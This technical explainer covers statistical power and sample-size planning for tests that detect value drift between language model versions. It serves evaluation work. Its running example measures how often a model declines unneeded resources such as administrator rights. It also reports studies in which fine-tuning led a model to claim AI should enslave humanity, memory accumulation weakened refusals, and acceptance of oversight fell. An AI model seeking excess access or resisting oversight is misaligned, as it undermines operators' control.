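# Power analysis and sample-size planning for detecting value drift in language models

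## What a test for value drift measures and what power means

Value drift is a change in how often or how strongly a language model's answers express a given value from one version of the model to another. A test for value drift puts the same questions to both versions and compares the answers. Power analysis is a statistical method for calculating in advance how large such a test must be to detect a change of a given size.

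Suppose operators sometimes offer a model more than its task needs, such as wider file access or extra computing time. The model declines 85% of the time before an update and 80% after it. The 85% figure is realistic. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured about that rate on questions of this kind for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The five-point fall may mean that the update made the model more likely to take what it does not need. It may also be chance, because a language model's answer to the same question varies between attempts, and a different set of questions would have produced different percentages.

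### Why a model's values can change after release

A company that sells access to a model can change what it serves under the same name without customers seeing the change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decide on investments in a start-up whose founder varied only in name and university, then repeated the audit a year later with the same dated identifier and byte-identical prompts. The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, and the overall pattern of biases differed significantly. The cause is unknown, partly because the first audit did not log which model the provider reported serving. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how one endpoint handled delusional and conspiratorial conversations, and found that its behaviour reversed completely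 between two tests two months apart, though the study used only 14 opening prompts.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) documents drift in a Claude model under an identifier that Anthropic describes as a frozen snapshot. At the same low effort setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none of its answers later. A "version" here therefore means a model together with its settings, including whether it reasons before it answers.

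Customers also change models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on their own data. Kaplan reviews the evidence that this has side effects. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, its answers to unrelated questions included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken the effects of a model's safety training.

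A third route is continual learning, in which a system keeps changing as people use it, though often only its stored notes change. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let AI agents build up a memory of harmless web tasks without changing the models' weights. On a safety benchmark for web agents, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. When they replaced the memory with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 17% and 38%, so the memory's content seems to have caused the increase. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a larger effect in one coding agent, whose refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% after it accumulated memory.

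Some figures of this kind are a poor guide to how much drift to expect. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools with paired agents that cannot. The design is sound, but the researchers searched for task sequences on which the self-modifying agent failed and its partner did not. Their rates therefore show that such failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

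### From answers to a paired difference

People with access to a model's internal states can look for drift there, but everyone else has to ask the model questions. A behavioural test of this kind has several layers of questions.

An item is one distinct question or scenario. In the running case, one item might describe an operator who offers the model permanent administrator rights for a job that needs only read access to a single folder. A paraphrase is a rewording of that item meant to ask the same thing. Each wording goes to the model as a prompt, and each reply is an answer. An answer scores 1 if it declines the offer and 0 if it accepts or hedges.

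Suppose the test has 30 items with six paraphrases each, the layout Kaplan used, and each model version answers every prompt twice, giving 12 answers per item. On the administrator-rights item, the old version declines 11 times out of 12 and the new version 9 times, so their average scores are 92% and 75%. The paired difference for this item is the new average minus the old one, or −17 points. The average falls by less on other items and rises on a few. The estimated shift is the mean of all 30 paired differences, here −5 points.

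Subtracting item by item gives the same −5 as subtracting the two overall percentages, but with much less uncertainty. Some offers are harder to decline than others, and both versions tend to accept the same ones. Comparing each item with itself removes that shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the gain depends on how closely the two sets of item scores correlate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated frontier models on popular benchmarks, and the correlation between two versions of one model should usually be higher.

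The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated shift. It equals the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of items. If the 30 paired differences have a standard deviation of 13.7 points, the standard error is 13.7/√30, or 2.5 points. The differences would have that standard deviation if each version's item scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.77. If the evaluator had instead given each version its own set of 30 items, the standard error would have been 5.2 points.

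### False alarms, misses and the factor of 2.8

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of drift when the true shift is zero, and a miss is a report of no detectable drift when the shift is real.

The significance level is the false-alarm rate that the evaluator accepts, conventionally 5%. If nothing has changed, estimates from repeated tests would form a bell curve around zero, with 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of it. With a standard error of 2.5 points, that range runs from −4.9 to +4.9. The evaluator reports drift when the estimate falls outside this range, as the observed −5 narrowly does. But 1.96 is the cut-off for large samples. With 30 items it is nearer 2.05 standard errors, or 5.1 points, so the same result would not count as drift. Because such a small correction changes the outcome, the result is weak evidence either way.

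Power is the probability that the test detects a shift of a stated size if the shift is real. Suppose the update lowered the rate by 5 points. Estimates from repeated tests would scatter around −5, and only about half of them would fall beyond the detection cutoff of −4.9. A test of this size therefore has roughly 50% power to detect a 5-point drop.

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) turns the question round and asks how large a true shift must be for the test to detect it with a chosen probability, usually 80%. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, derives it by adding two distances. The first runs from zero to the cut-off and measures 1.96 standard errors. The second runs from the cut-off to the true shift. For 80% of the estimates to fall beyond the cut-off, the centre of their bell curve must lie 0.84 standard errors past it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point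 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The sum is

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

In the running example, the smallest fall the test can reliably detect is 2.8 × 2.5, or 7 percentage points. It can reliably detect a fall from 85% to 78%, but not one from 85% to 80%.

The factor changes with the error rates. At 90% power it is 3.24, which raises the MDE to 8.1 points, and at 95% power it is 3.6, for an MDE of 9 points. Kaplan notes that anyone who regards a miss as the worse error, because an unsafe model then passes, would choose the higher power and use more items. Bloom prefers a one-sided test, which looks only for a change of the expected sign and needs a smaller sample. Its factor is 2.49, and its MDE here would be 6.2 points. A one-sided test suits a job-training programme, which is meant to raise earnings, better than it suits drift. Facchini used a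 two-sided test because a provider's change can make a bias larger or smaller.

An estimate below the MDE can still be statistically significant, because the MDE is the smallest true shift that a test can reliably detect, while the cut-off for significance applies to the test's estimate of that shift. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* corrects the common belief that such estimates cannot be significant, and gives the rule of thumb that an estimate about 70% as large as the MDE will be.

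Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, precision is expensive. Halving the MDE takes four times as many independent items. If further items are as varied as the first 30, and each receives the same number of answers, the running case scales like this:

| Items | Standard error (points) | MDE at 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.50 | 7.00 |
| 60 | 1.77 | 4.95 |
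| 120 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| 480 | 0.63 | 1.75 |

About 60 items would therefore suffice for the five-point fall. The full sample-size formula also lets the number of answers per item vary.

### Items, prompts and answers

The example contains 30 items, 180 prompts and 360 answers from each version. Its sample size is 30, the number of items, because that is the number under the square root. It would be wrong to report the sample size as 360, or as 720 for the two versions together.

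The reason is easiest to see in an extreme design with ten items and 100 answers to each, making 1,000 answers per version. Suppose the update changed the model's behaviour on only one in ten of all possible items, and lowered the rate of declining by 50 points on those. The average shift over all possible items is again 5 points. An evaluator who draws ten items at random has a 35% chance of drawing none of the affected ones and so finding no drift. There is also a 26% chance of drawing two or more, and so estimating a shift of about 10 points or higher. Collecting more answers per item would not fix either problem, because it only measures more precisely the shift on the ten items already chosen. Drift this uneven is plausible. In the Claude case, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that one component of the model's bias had halved while a closely related one had not moved.

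Miller points out that several answers to one question are not independent draws, so a standard error computed from the pooled answers is wrong, sometimes by a lot. In an illustration Miller uses, the chance of a favourable answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across items. With ten items and 100 answers each, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points for one version's score, when the correct figure is 9.2. Comparing two versions on the same items removes part of the variation between items, and this mistake matters little if an update shifts every item by about the same amount, but nobody knows before running the test whether it will.

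In published studies, the number of observations can far exceed the number of independent units. Facchini made 5,400 calls to each model in each run, all about a single start-up pitch, and rightly based the inference on the 36 founder names. Kirgis and colleagues collected 2,240 human gradings from 56 conversations, 14 for each combination of model and interface, and computed their confidence intervals across conversations. By the same reasoning, Kaplan counts eight independent units in an eight-question evaluation by Betley and colleagues, however many replies it gathers.

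Six paraphrases of one scenario give an evaluator more information than a single wording but less than six separate scenarios would. Statisticians express the loss relative to separate scenarios as a design effect.

This assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the questions tested. *New Report*, issued by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed list of questions from performance across the wider set of similar questions. If the claim concerns only the ten items on the list, 1,000 answers are ample evidence for it. A claim that the model has become less inclined to decline resources it does not need concerns the wider set, from which the evaluator has sampled only ten questions.

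## Choosing the shift to detect and the questions it must hold for

The number of items a test needs depends on choices that researchers can't get from a formula: which questions the result must hold for, how to score an answer, which version of the model to compare with, and how small a shift still matters.

### The listed questions or the value in general

A result in the running case could support a narrow claim about the 30 offers tested or a broad one about unneeded resources in general. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the difference with two titles for an imaginary brain-scanning paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the title about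 nouns and verbs, although the usual analysis supports only the one about the six words.

Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers treat words as a fixed effect when they assume those are the only words of interest, and as a random effect when they assume the words are a sample of those they could have used. If they treat the words as fixed and then make a claim about language in general, they leave out a source of chance error. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases false alarms were at least ten times as frequent as intended, so an intended rate of 5% would become 50% or more.

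Collecting more responses to the same few stimuli raises power only up to a limit. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments*, showed that as the number of participants grows, power typically levels off below 100%, at a maximum that depends on the stimuli and may be low. In a drift test, answers correspond to participants and items to stimuli. In the earlier example of an update that lowers the rate of declining by 50 points on one item in ten, the true shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points across items. With ten items the standard error cannot fall below 15/√10, or 4.7 points, so the MDE stays above 13 points even with unlimited answers. Reliably detecting the average shift of 5 points would take about 71 items.

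NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on a benchmark's fixed list of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set "generalized accuracy". The report tests 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

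The narrow claim takes less data to establish, because only the variation between answers adds to its uncertainty. It is the right claim when the questions are a complete list, such as 40 requests that a contract says a model must refuse. For most drift tests the broad claim is the useful one, because values seldom come as a complete list and a user will almost never ask exactly what the evaluator asked. The broad claim requires no special method. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), a statistical model that treats questions as random reproduces Miller's paired comparison, so the standard error in the running case already accounts for the choice of questions.

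The choice can change a published conclusion. An earlier study reported that 25 language models did worse on reworded versions of 100 school maths problems than on the originals, and took this as evidence that they lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with the problems as a random effect. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still do slightly worse on the reworded problems, since 100 problems are too few to reliably detect small drops, but the data do not establish a drop for any one of them.

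Items that an evaluator has made up are also not really a random sample. The standard error covers only further items written the same way, so a test whose items all concern file permissions provides no evidence about offers of money. *The generalizability crisis* argues that the verbal claim and the statistical model must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. One way to do this is to list the kinds of situation the claim covers, collect many more candidate items than the test needs, and draw the test items from them at random.

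### A percentage, a graded score or a distribution over stances

A shift is easiest to act on when it is measured as a percentage of answers, but someone has to decide which answers count. Under the scoring Kaplan used, a model's score drops as much when it starts to hedge as when it starts to accept what it is offered. A yes-or-no label also misses replies that are still acceptable but more self-serving than before.

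A graded score can register such partial changes. Kaplan had another AI model rate stored replies from 1 to 7, and the ratings mostly agreed with the yes-or-no labels but added little. For the reasoning version of Qwen fine-tuned on correct advice, 97% of replies already scored 7, so the ratings had almost no room to rise. Kaplan therefore advises writing questions on which the model's initial scores are away from both ends of the scale. However, answers vary more in the middle of a scale, so detecting the same shift there takes more items.

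Some value questions, such as those about immigration or abortion, have no aligned answer, and an evaluator may only want to know whether the model's stance has moved. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for this. It uses 50 questions on each of 11 topics, drawn at random from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each version of the model answers every question five times at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the answers vary.

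GPT-4o then classifies each answer as supporting, neutral towards or opposing the topic. The researchers do not simply record its choice. They take the log-probability that GPT-4o assigns to each of the three labels and convert these into probabilities that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.2 for support, −2.0 for neutral and −3.5 for oppose. Raising *e* to each power gives 0.82, 0.14 and 0.03, and dividing each by their sum gives 83%, 14% and 3%. Averaging over the five answers produces a stance distribution for the question, and averaging over the 50 questions produces one for the topic. The drift magnitude for a stance is then

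drift magnitude = later probability of the stance − earlier probability of the stance.

When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic data set, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

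Keeping separate probabilities for support, neutrality and opposition preserves changes that a single score would lose. After one further kind of training, the probability of a neutral stance on abortion fell by 0.13, while support rose by 0.07 and opposition by 0.06. If support were scored as +1, neutral as 0 and opposition as −1, the average would have moved by only 0.01. The probabilities measure GPT-4o's confidence in its classification of an answer's stance, not the strength of that stance, so a mild endorsement and a fervent one can both come out as 99% support.

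Suppose a version gives five answers per question, each with a clear stance, and tends to support a position half the time. Its share of support on one question then has a standard error of 22 points, and the difference between two such versions has a standard error of 32 points, so only a near-complete reversal would stand out. Averaging over a topic's 50 questions reduces the standard error of the difference to 32/√50, or 4.5 points, which gives an MDE of about 12.5 points for a claim about those 50 questions. The MDE would be lower if the answers were more consistent, and higher for a claim about the topic in general. The rise of 0.38 is well above the 12.5-point threshold, but a change of 0.05 is below it. Pooling all 550 questions would not help much, because support for abortion and support for immigration are different values.

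### The reference version

An evaluator who has just fine-tuned a model can compare it with the unmodified model or with a matched benign fine-tune, a copy trained the same way on harmless data. Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions, once with subtly harmful answers and once with correct ones. Training on the correct answers alone made the models refuse fewer harmful requests than before, by 19 points for Llama and by 31 for Qwen with its reasoning off. These figures are rough because they come from 35 questions and a test that could reliably detect only shifts of 20 points or more. Even so, an evaluator who compared the harmful fine-tune only with the unmodified model would have blamed the harmful content for damage that fine-tuning does anyway.

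The choice of reference also matters on the self-interest questions. With reasoning off, the unmodified Qwen gave the aligned answer 83% of the time, the correct-advice version 88% and the harmful-advice version 45%. The harmful-advice version therefore shifted by 38 points relative to the unmodified model and by 43 points relative to the correct-advice version. The 5-point difference between these estimates is as large as the whole shift in the running case.

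A matched fine-tune is the right reference for testing whether particular training data caused a change. The unmodified model is a better reference for release decisions, because users will experience the total change whatever its cause. Kaplan recommends running both comparisons. Outsiders who monitor a provider's updates must use the earlier version, since they cannot retrain the model.

That earlier version may no longer be available in the form they tested. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* describes an attempt to restore the June behaviour of a supposedly frozen Claude model by requesting maximum effort, but the model then reasoned before every answer, which it had not done in June. An evaluator should therefore save the reference version's answers with their dates and, while the provider still offers that version, question it again alongside the new one.

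### The smallest shift that would change a decision

A test should be able to detect the smallest shift that would make someone act differently, for example by withdrawing an update. The size of that shift depends on its consequences. If operators make a model 10,000 unneeded offers a month, a fall from 85% to 80% in the share it declines means 500 more that it does not decline, and a one-point fall means 100 more. The starting rate also matters. A five-point fall from 85% raises the rate of not declining by a third, from 15% to 20%, whereas the same fall from 99% raises it sixfold, from 1% to 6%.

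Setting the size beforehand also gives words such as "small" a definite meaning. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, causes minimal or no value drift. Yet one change they report for this stage is a rise of 0.27 in the probability of supporting climate action. That is smaller than many of the shifts from earlier training, but an evaluator who had decided to act on a change of 0.10 would call it drift.

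Planning a test around the shift found in an earlier study can leave it with too few items, because the earlier estimate may be too large. In a preliminary run, Kaplan saw self-interest worsen by about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. With new questions, the shift was 12 points. Some shrinkage was likely, because Kaplan had picked self-interest for having moved so much, and large estimates from small studies are often partly luck. A test planned for 80% power at 18 points has only about 46% power at 12. The evaluator would need 2.25 times as many items to get back to 80%.

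Standardised effect sizes, which divide a difference by its standard deviation, are even less safe to borrow. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, reanalysed a word-recognition experiment with 1,020 participants and an effect of 16 milliseconds. The standardised effect was 0.19 when they averaged each participant's reaction times over 20 words and 0.87 when they averaged over 420, because averaging over more words reduced the noise without changing the effect in milliseconds. The standardised effect for paired differences also depends on the number of answers per item, so the target shift should be stated in percentage points or scale points.

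### Shifts that cancel in the average

Suppose an update makes the model decline 15 percentage points more often when an operator offers file access, and 15 points less often when the operator offers computing time. If half the items are of each kind, the average shift is zero. With 480 items, the evaluator would estimate that average very precisely and report no drift.

On tests of knowledge, a small change in the average can also hide larger changes on individual questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 exam questions to successive versions of two small models, ten times each. Llama's average rose by 1.6 points between versions 3 and 3.1, but Cacioli classed 11% of the questions as reliably improved and 10% as reliably worse. Qwen's average rose by 2.8 points, with 15% improved and 13% worse. These counts are probably too high, because a change of two answers in ten was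 enough to qualify, and a question that a model answers correctly half the time would change that much by chance about half the time. But 71% of the Llama questions classed as changed had moved by at least four answers in ten, which chance seldom produces. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, make the same point about separate models. Two models whose totals differed by 14 out of 5,761 items can succeed on different items.

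Averaging over several values can hide drift even when none of them shift in opposite directions. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven values fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, although self-interest dropped by 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16.

The usual protection is to decide in advance which values and kinds of situation need their own result, and to give each enough items. This takes many more items. Seven separate tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent and nothing has changed. Dividing the significance level by seven brings that chance back to about 5%, but each test then needs about 60% more items. A less demanding addition is to report how widely the shifts vary between items alongside their average. Cacioli recommends doing this with a churn rate, the share of items that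 changed reliably in either direction. An evaluator can estimate that spread only by separating it from the variation between repeated answers.

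## Using a pilot to separate variation between items from variation between answers

An evaluator can use a pilot, a small trial run of the test with both versions, to estimate the two variances that determine how large the full test must be. The answer variance, σ², measures how much one version's scores vary when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. The shift variance, ω², measures how much the true shift differs from item to item.

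### The two parts of one version's variance

For simplicity, suppose the offers in the running case fall into two equal groups. The old version always declines the offers in one group and declines those in the other 70% of the time, so it declines 85% overall. The variance of a yes-or-no score is the rate times one minus the rate, so a single answer to a randomly chosen item has a variance of 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275.

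Some of that variance comes from the choice of item. The two groups' rates lie 15 points above and below the average, so the variance between items is 0.15², or 0.0225. The rest comes from the answers. They never vary in the first group and have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the second, for an average of 0.105. The two parts add up to 0.1275, as the law of total variance requires:

total variance = variance of the items' true rates + average variance of the answers within an item.

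An item's true rate, *x*, is the share of answers that would score 1 if the version answered forever. When an evaluator averages K answers per item, only the second part shrinks:

variance of an item's average score = Var(*x*) + σ²/K.

In Miller's example, where true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, collecting two answers per item instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from variation between items.

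### Why shared difficulty drops out of a difference

Now suppose the new version still declines every offer in the first group but only 60% of those in the second, for an average of 80%. Each rate is 20 points from that average, so the variance between items is 0.04. If an evaluator gave each version its own set of items, the comparison would have to include the sum of the two versions' variances, 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0625.

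With the same items for both versions, what matters is how much the shift varies. It is zero in the first group and −10 points in the second. Each lies 5 points from the average shift of −5, so the shift variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. In general, with A for the old version and B for the new,

ω² = Var(*x*_A) + Var(*x*_B) − 2 Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B).

The covariance measures how much the two versions' rates rise and fall together across items. Here it is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and the formula again gives 0.0225 + 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.0025. If the update had lowered the rate by exactly five points on every item, ω² would be zero, no matter how much the offers differed in difficulty.

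Chance variation between answers does not cancel in this way. If the old version happens to accept an offer that it usually declines, the new version is no more likely to do the same, so the two versions' answer variances add:

variance of a paired difference = ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K.

In the two-group example, the answer variances are 0.105 and 0.12. With one answer per item from each version, answers contribute 0.225 to the variance of a paired difference and items contribute 0.0025.

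The formula requires independent answers. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that a provider's caching would violate this requirement. If the provider returned stored copies of its first reply, all five answers would be identical, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute all the variation to the items.

### Running the pilot

Suppose the evaluator draws 30 items at random from the pool that will supply the full test, uses one wording of each, and collects five answers per item from each of the two model versions, for 300 answers in all. The calculation has four steps.

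1. For each item and each version, compute the average of the five scores and their variance, dividing the sum of squared deviations by 4, not 5. For a version that declines four times out of five, the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.2.
2. Average these variances over the 30 items to get σ²_A for the old version and σ²_B for the new one.
3. Subtract the old version's average from the new version's on each item, and compute the variance of the 30 paired differences, dividing by 29. Call this S².
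4. Remove the part of S² that comes from the answers: ω² = S² − (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K.

Suppose S² is 0.05 and both answer variances are 0.10. Then ω² = 0.05 − 0.20/5 = 0.01. The observed differences have a standard deviation of about 22 points, but the true shifts have a standard deviation of only 10 points, because answer noise accounts for four fifths of the variance in the observed differences.

These figures are somewhat worse than those assumed earlier for the layout with 12 answers per item. If different wordings behave like repeated answers, that layout would have a standard error of 3.0 points instead of 2.5, and an MDE of 8.3 points instead of 7.

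The subtraction in step 4 is easy to leave out. Miller's recipe omits it and computes ω² directly from the item averages, which is why Miller asks for earlier data with K well above 1. At K = 5 that recipe would give 0.05 in the running case, five times too high. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 1,000 answers per problem from each model as the truth. Without the correction, estimates from five answers per problem were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems, because adding problems does not reduce the bias.

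Running the whole test five times and comparing the overall scores doesn't measure item noise, because every run uses the same items. The spread of those scores is also a poor measure of answer noise. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of answer noise from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one from the question-level scores.

The pilot must use the same temperature as the full test. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing it to reduce noise. If a version's chances of answering "true" are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across items, then at temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so every rate becomes 0% or 100% and the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. In a drift test, a fall from 51% to 49% on one item would then look like a complete reversal, and a fall from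 95% to 60% would not show up. Wang found a similar tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise in the comparisons came from variation between items at a temperature of 0.2 and from variation between answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

The one legitimate way to remove answer noise entirely is to use the answer's token probability as the score. Miller recommends this when a version answers in a single token without reasoning first and the provider reveals the token probabilities.

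### How little 30 items reveal about the shift variance

The estimate of 0.01 for ω² is very rough. If the paired differences are roughly bell-shaped, S² follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with 29 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of items. The 95% interval for the true variance runs from 29 × 0.05/45.7 to 29 × 0.05/16.0, or from 0.032 to 0.090. Subtracting the answers' share of 0.04 leaves ω² between zero and about 0.05. If the update changes a few items a lot, the differences are not bell-shaped and the uncertainty is greater still.

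Clinical researchers face the same problem when they use a small pilot to plan a trial. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (Whitehead, Julious and colleagues, 2015) describes Browne's remedy, which is to plan with the upper 80% confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate itself. Browne argued that the main trial then has the intended power in at least 80% of cases. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* explains that using the 50% limit, which is close to the plain estimate, gives the intended power only half the time.

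With 30 items, the 80% limit is 1.29 times the estimate. Using this limit raises S² from 0.05 to 0.0645 and ω² from 0.01 to about 0.025. If the full test collects five answers per item, the evaluator then needs 29% more items. If it collects a very large number of answers per item, ω² makes up nearly all the variance, and the evaluator needs almost two and a half times as many items.

A larger pilot would narrow the range. Whitehead and colleagues list rules of thumb for two-armed trials that range from 24 to 70 participants, but in a drift pilot, unlike a clinical trial, the evaluator can also ask each version the same question again. Suppose ω² is 0.01 and the evaluator collects 20 answers per item instead of five. The answers' share of S² falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the 95% interval for ω² shrinks to roughly 0.003 to 0.026. Collecting the same 1,200 answers from 120 items, with five answers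 each, gives an interval from about zero to 0.026 and requires writing 90 more items.

### When the estimate comes out negative

Subtraction can also produce a negative estimate of ω², even though a true variance cannot be negative. If the true value is 0.01, about 23% of pilots with 30 items and five answers per item will have an S² below 0.04 and therefore give a negative estimate. Thompson (1962), in *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components*, called such estimates a frequent obstacle and proposed a maximum-likelihood method that avoids them. SAS's *Negative Variance Component Estimates*, a help page for its statistics software, lists outliers and ordinary variability in the data among the causes.

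Many analysts replace a negative estimate with zero. *Extending DerSimonian and Laird's methodology to perform network meta‐analyses* follows this convention for combining clinical trials and notes that it makes the estimates too high on average. This upward bias may make plans cautious on average, but it does not help an evaluator whose own pilot gives an estimate of zero. With ω² = 0, the formula implies that enough answers to a single item would detect any shift. The statistics paper *Analysis of variance* objects more generally that zero is at the edge of the possible values, and that setting a variance to zero on such evidence makes results look more precise than they are.

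A cautious planner treats a negative estimate of ω² as a sign that ω² is too small for this pilot to measure, and plans with an upper limit instead. Suppose S² is 0.035 and the answers' share of it is expected to be 0.04, so the estimate is −0.005. The 80% upper limit for S² is 0.045, which gives an ω² of 0.005. The 95% upper limit is 0.057, which gives 0.017. The 95% limit seems the better choice because an S² smaller than the answers' share must have come out low by chance.

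The planner can also set a floor by asking how uneven a drift the test ought to catch. If an update changes a share *f* of the items by equal amounts, leaves the rest alone, and produces an average shift of δ, then

ω² = δ²(1 − *f*)/*f*.

For an average shift of five points, this gives a minimum ω² of 0.0025 if half the items change and 0.0225 if one in ten does. This minimum is useful even before the new version exists, when the evaluator can measure σ²_A but not ω². The value of ω² depends on how evenly a particular update shifts the items, so an estimate from an earlier update may be too high or too low.

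Shift variance is harder to estimate than results from capability benchmarks can suggest. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each, and simulated 2,800 pilots by drawing half the problems and two of the five runs. None gave a negative estimate of the variance between items. But they were estimating how much one model's success rate varies between problems, which is a lot. Shift variance is what remains after most of that variation cancels, so it is much harder to distinguish from answer noise.

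### Wang's comparison of every pair of models

Wang provides the broadest measurements of these two components for differences between models. Wang compared every model with every other on the same questions, for more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks, and computed the standard error of each difference, whereas leaderboards usually give each model its own error bar. Where there were several answers per question, Wang split the standard error into "data noise", which corresponds to ω², and "prediction noise", which corresponds to the two answer variances. The plots leave out pairs whose difference exceeds five standard errors, because those differences are already clear.

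With one answer per question, the variance of a paired difference was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's average score. An evaluator could use this formula as a rough guess before running a pilot, but it assumes that models nearly always pass many questions and nearly always fail many others. At an average score of 85%, it predicts a variance of about 0.13, but the pilot figures in the running case imply 0.21, so a test planned with the formula would have too few items.

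More important for a drift test is Wang's finding that answer noise usually exceeds item noise in paired comparisons, especially at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from answers. Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

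| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) | MDE at 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 |

The 11 points and the later 2 to 4 points are cut-offs for significance, although Wang describes the fall as a reduction in the minimum detectable difference. The last column gives the corresponding MDEs, which are the cut-offs multiplied by 2.8/1.96.

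A second example is closer to a drift test because it compares two models trained from the same starting point. Wang evaluated both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, at successive checkpoints (saved stages of training). With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. When Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the paired difference was 3.5 standard errors. An unpaired analysis of the same data showed no meaningful difference.

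The improvement is about what the variance formula predicts. Wang puts the item standard error at roughly a sixth of the answer standard error. At that ratio, averaging five answers should make the comparison 2.1 times as sensitive, which matches the observed improvement (3.5/1.7 ≈ 2.1). But the five checkpoints are slightly different models, so averaging across them assumes that the gap between the two training runs stayed fairly steady.

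These are all capability tests, which score whether an answer is correct, and Wang says the findings may not apply to other kinds of evaluation. There is less evidence from value tests, but it agrees so far. In Kaplan's comparisons on self-interest, the models' own randomness made up 73% to 96% of the paired variability.

### Why other studies find that items dominate

Some studies seem to contradict Wang. In the programming data of Zhou and colleagues, answer noise made up a median of only 6.4% of the variance in a model's score, and unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On average, models got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems, which left little noise for repetition to average out. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) likewise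 found that repeated answers add hardly any information about a model's average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

Differences in temperature explain some of this, since Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, at which models' answers vary less. The main reason is that these studies measured the error in one model's average score, whereas Wang measured the error in a difference.

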